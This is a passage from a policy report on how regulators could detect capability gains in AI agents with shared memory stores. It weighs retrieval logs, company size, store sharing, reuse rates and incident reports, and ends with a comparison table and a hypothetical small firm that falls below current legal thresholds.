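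- **Account records** connect requests to a customer and help an investigator follow up a suspicious case. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and Google keeps its standard ones for 90, too short a time to show how a folder developed over a year.
- **Signed tool calls** let Anthropic or Google check that nobody altered a model's reasoning or tool request between steps. Ansari finds this the most robust of the twenty. A signature could help establish that the model asked to save a particular skill, but it wouldn't cover edits that a customer made to the file afterwards, and outsiders can't yet verify it for themselves.
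- **Permission rules** can stop an agent from using or sharing a new skill until it has passed checks in an isolated environment. Their main job is control, but the list of skills that a company rejected or withdrew would also interest a regulator.

Of these signals, only the activity recorded in retrieval logs has much chance of increasing with the value of a memory, and even those logs may omit a file that the agent opened directly. If a model runs on a private machine, no outside provider has logs. In that case, Ansari falls back on regulating the chips.

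Privacy is another obstacle. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to communications surveillance, and writes that it is unresolved whether existing privacy law permits monitoring detailed enough for enforcement. Counts of how often agents read each entry would reveal less than the text of their requests, so a regulator could reasonably start with the counts.

### The size of the company

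Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the large companies that build the most powerful models instead of measuring models or their uses at the outset. Part of their argument is that if models come to learn continuously while people use them, a legal definition of training compute might have to include all the compute used to run them, and almost any popular model would then pass the threshold.

They compare AI developers to banks. A pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve it as a product. A safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank mismanages its affairs, so regulators supervise the bank. An agent with a growing memory resembles the financial product because its safety depends on what the company does after launch.

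One illustrative proposal would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general AI. Such a company might have to disclose regularly whether it has found major new abilities in any of its models or systems, and report big decisions between those disclosures. For large developers, this neatly avoids having to decide when an old model with a better memory becomes a "new" one, a problem that compute definitions handle badly.

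A company's spending still doesn't rise when its agents learn. Spending works as a signal only because the duties cover everything the company does. It is recorded in company accounts, which auditors know how to check. A developer could split itself into several smaller firms, but banking and labour law already have tests for treating jointly controlled companies as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such tricks to be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms.

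The $500 million revenue test in the state laws applies only to companies already over the compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider rules that would cover any company that met either a compute test or a spending test. Such a rule would cover a high-spending company even if it combined a strong memory system with a model below the compute threshold.

It would still miss a small firm. If dangerous abilities spread to systems well behind the leading ones, Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they "do not have any very good answer", though they recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. Röttger and colleagues chose user numbers over revenue and staff for a similar reason, because even a small provider can serve many people.

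### What the store can reveal

The most direct signal of memory is the store itself. Its size is the easiest property to measure but among the least useful, as the 413 files in the *Pokémon Red* experiment showed. Consolidation can shrink a store while improving it. Size also depends on the format. One short program can replace a hundred worked examples, and if a law counts files, a company can pack a thousand notes into one file.

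A regulator could learn more from the number of agents that share a store. Suppose 10,000 agents each complete ten tasks a day, and a useful trick turns up by chance once in 100,000 tasks. An agent working alone would need about 27 years on average to find it. Together the agents would find it about once a day, and all of them could use it the next morning. This works only if an agent saves the trick and retrieval later selects it, and harnesses often failed at both in the grid-puzzle experiments. Still, sharing determines how much experience could reach each agent, and a wrong note would spread as fast as a useful one.

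The reuse rate shows whether agents draw on that experience. A regulator could define it as the share of tasks in which an agent reads an entry from an earlier task. A store of 10,000 entries that agents never open adds nothing, while 80 entries that they read on every task may matter a great deal. The rate does not measure the quality of entries, so a false note that an agent reads often, such as Claude's about the building in *Pokémon Red*, would still raise it.

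An operator can separate useful entries from merely popular ones by withholding them at random. Suppose agents are about to read an entry 100,000 times, and the harness hides it in 5% of those cases. The operator can then compare 5,000 tasks without the entry to 95,000 with it. For success rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.25/5,000 + 0.25/95,000) ≈ 1.4 percentage points.

This is a small reset baseline that runs during ordinary work. It gives some customers a worse answer, so an operator shouldn't use it on safety warnings. It also wouldn't show how much an entry helps with a dangerous task that no customer has attempted.

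The origin of a library entry matters because a small model can use methods that a large one produced. If most of a library's skills came from a model above the compute threshold, a regulator has a reason to test the smaller model with the library attached. Some memory systems already record which session or earlier lesson an entry came from. But that record is lost when somebody copies the text into a new file, and a firm that wants to hide a skill's origin can have its own model rewrite the skill.

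Whoever operates the store holds all of this information. The operator may be the model's developer, but is often a customer or a small company that no AI law requires to report anything.

### Incident reports

Accidents provide evidence without any company having to look for it. In the EU, providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the Commission (The Star, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, 2025). The state laws require similar reporting for frontier models.

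Incident reports arrive only after an agent has done harm, and a period without them is limited evidence of safety. If agents complete 100,000 tasks without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as three in 100,000, at 95% confidence. That calculation also assumes that the agents stay the same, so it doesn't cover agents that have since added a hundred skills to their library.

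Incident reports would be more useful if they included a copy of the agent's memory at the time of the incident. Investigators could find the entry the agent had followed, see where it came from, and have the operator remove it for every agent that shares the store. Without a copy, investigators may find that consolidation has already rewritten the evidence. Companies can hide incidents or classify them as minor, so a regulator should expect to receive too few reports.

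### The signals side by side

| Signal | What it measures | Who holds the data | Does it change when memory adds ability? | How it errs or how companies can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning ability and tools (Annex XIII) | How well a model can learn and act | The model's provider | When the model gains a memory tool, but not as the store fills | Ignores the store's contents; rewards providers for not testing |
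| User numbers (Annex XIII) | How widely people use a model | Companies that host it | Only if better agents attract users | Misses one user with many agents; hides the users of apps |
| Rules on continued learning | Departures from approved limits in high-risk uses | The system's provider | Yes, if learning goes beyond the limits | Omits most general assistants; providers can declare vague limits |
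| Advance change plans | Planned changes and test results | The company that runs the agent | Yes, if tests include the memory | Averages hide narrow gains; small steps add up unnoticed |
| Monitoring of use | Requests, tokens and retrieved entries | Large AI services | Retrieval logs may; token counts can fall | Private machines have no outside logs; records expire |
| Company size | Spending or revenue | The company and its auditors | No | Misses small firms; companies can split up |
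| The shared store | Sharing, reuse and origin of entries | The store's operator | Often, though size is unreliable | Popular notes can be wrong; rewriting hides their origin |
| Repeated tests | Ability with and without memory | The tester | Yes | Expensive; limited to the tasks chosen |
| Incident reports | Harm that has occurred | Operators and victims | Only after something goes wrong | Late; companies can leave incidents out |

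### A small firm with 10,000 agents

A hypothetical firm downloads an open-weight model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations. It has 40 staff, $30 million in annual revenue and a thousand business customers in the EU. Each customer has ten agents, for a total of 10,000, and each agent completes ten tasks a day. The agents share a library of 400 skills, many written by a much stronger model, and add new ones as they work. If each skill has the median size of 7.2 kilobytes, the library takes up 2.9 megabytes, about as much as one photograph.

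The model's training compute was half the European threshold and a twentieth of the American one. The firm has done no training, so the European one-third rule for modified models doesn't make it a provider either.

The company's size doesn't draw regulators' attention either. Its revenue would have to grow almost seventeenfold to reach $500 million, and it has never trained a frontier model.

The 10,000 agents belong to only a thousand business users, a tenth of the number needed for the presumption in Annex XIII. Other companies may offer the same open model to many more, but someone would have to add up their figures. The Commission could still designate the model because of its autonomy and tools. The original developer would then have duties connected with agents it can't see, even though the firm that built the library would have no duties as the model's provider.

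The rules on continued learning depend on the use for which the firm markets its agents. From December 2027, if it markets them for ranking job applicants, it will have to assess them before selling them and declare how they may change. It probably won't have to do either if it sells them as general office assistants.

The firm runs the model on servers it controls, so the large AI services have no logs of its requests. If the firm rents those servers, the cloud company could see how much computing it buys but not which skills the agents read. The firm's own retrieval logs, if it keeps any, would show which skills they read.

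Neither the state laws nor the EU's incident-reporting duty for models with systemic risk covers the firm, so any reports would probably come from customers or journalists.

A regulator would therefore learn the most about this firm from its library. The firm's agents add experience from 100,000 tasks a day, and many of the library's skills came from a stronger model. A modest rule could require operators to register any store that thousands of agents both read and write, and to state where its entries come from. The regulator could then select a few operators for tests with and without the library, or ask them for change plans.

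A rule like this would cover many harmless memory stores. A retailer whose 10,000 customer-service agents share notes about refunds would have to register too, though filling in the form would take little effort. A firm trying to avoid registration could divide its store into twenty smaller ones and copy new skills between them every night. The regulator would have to treat stores that regularly exchange entries as one store, much as banking law treats companies under common control.
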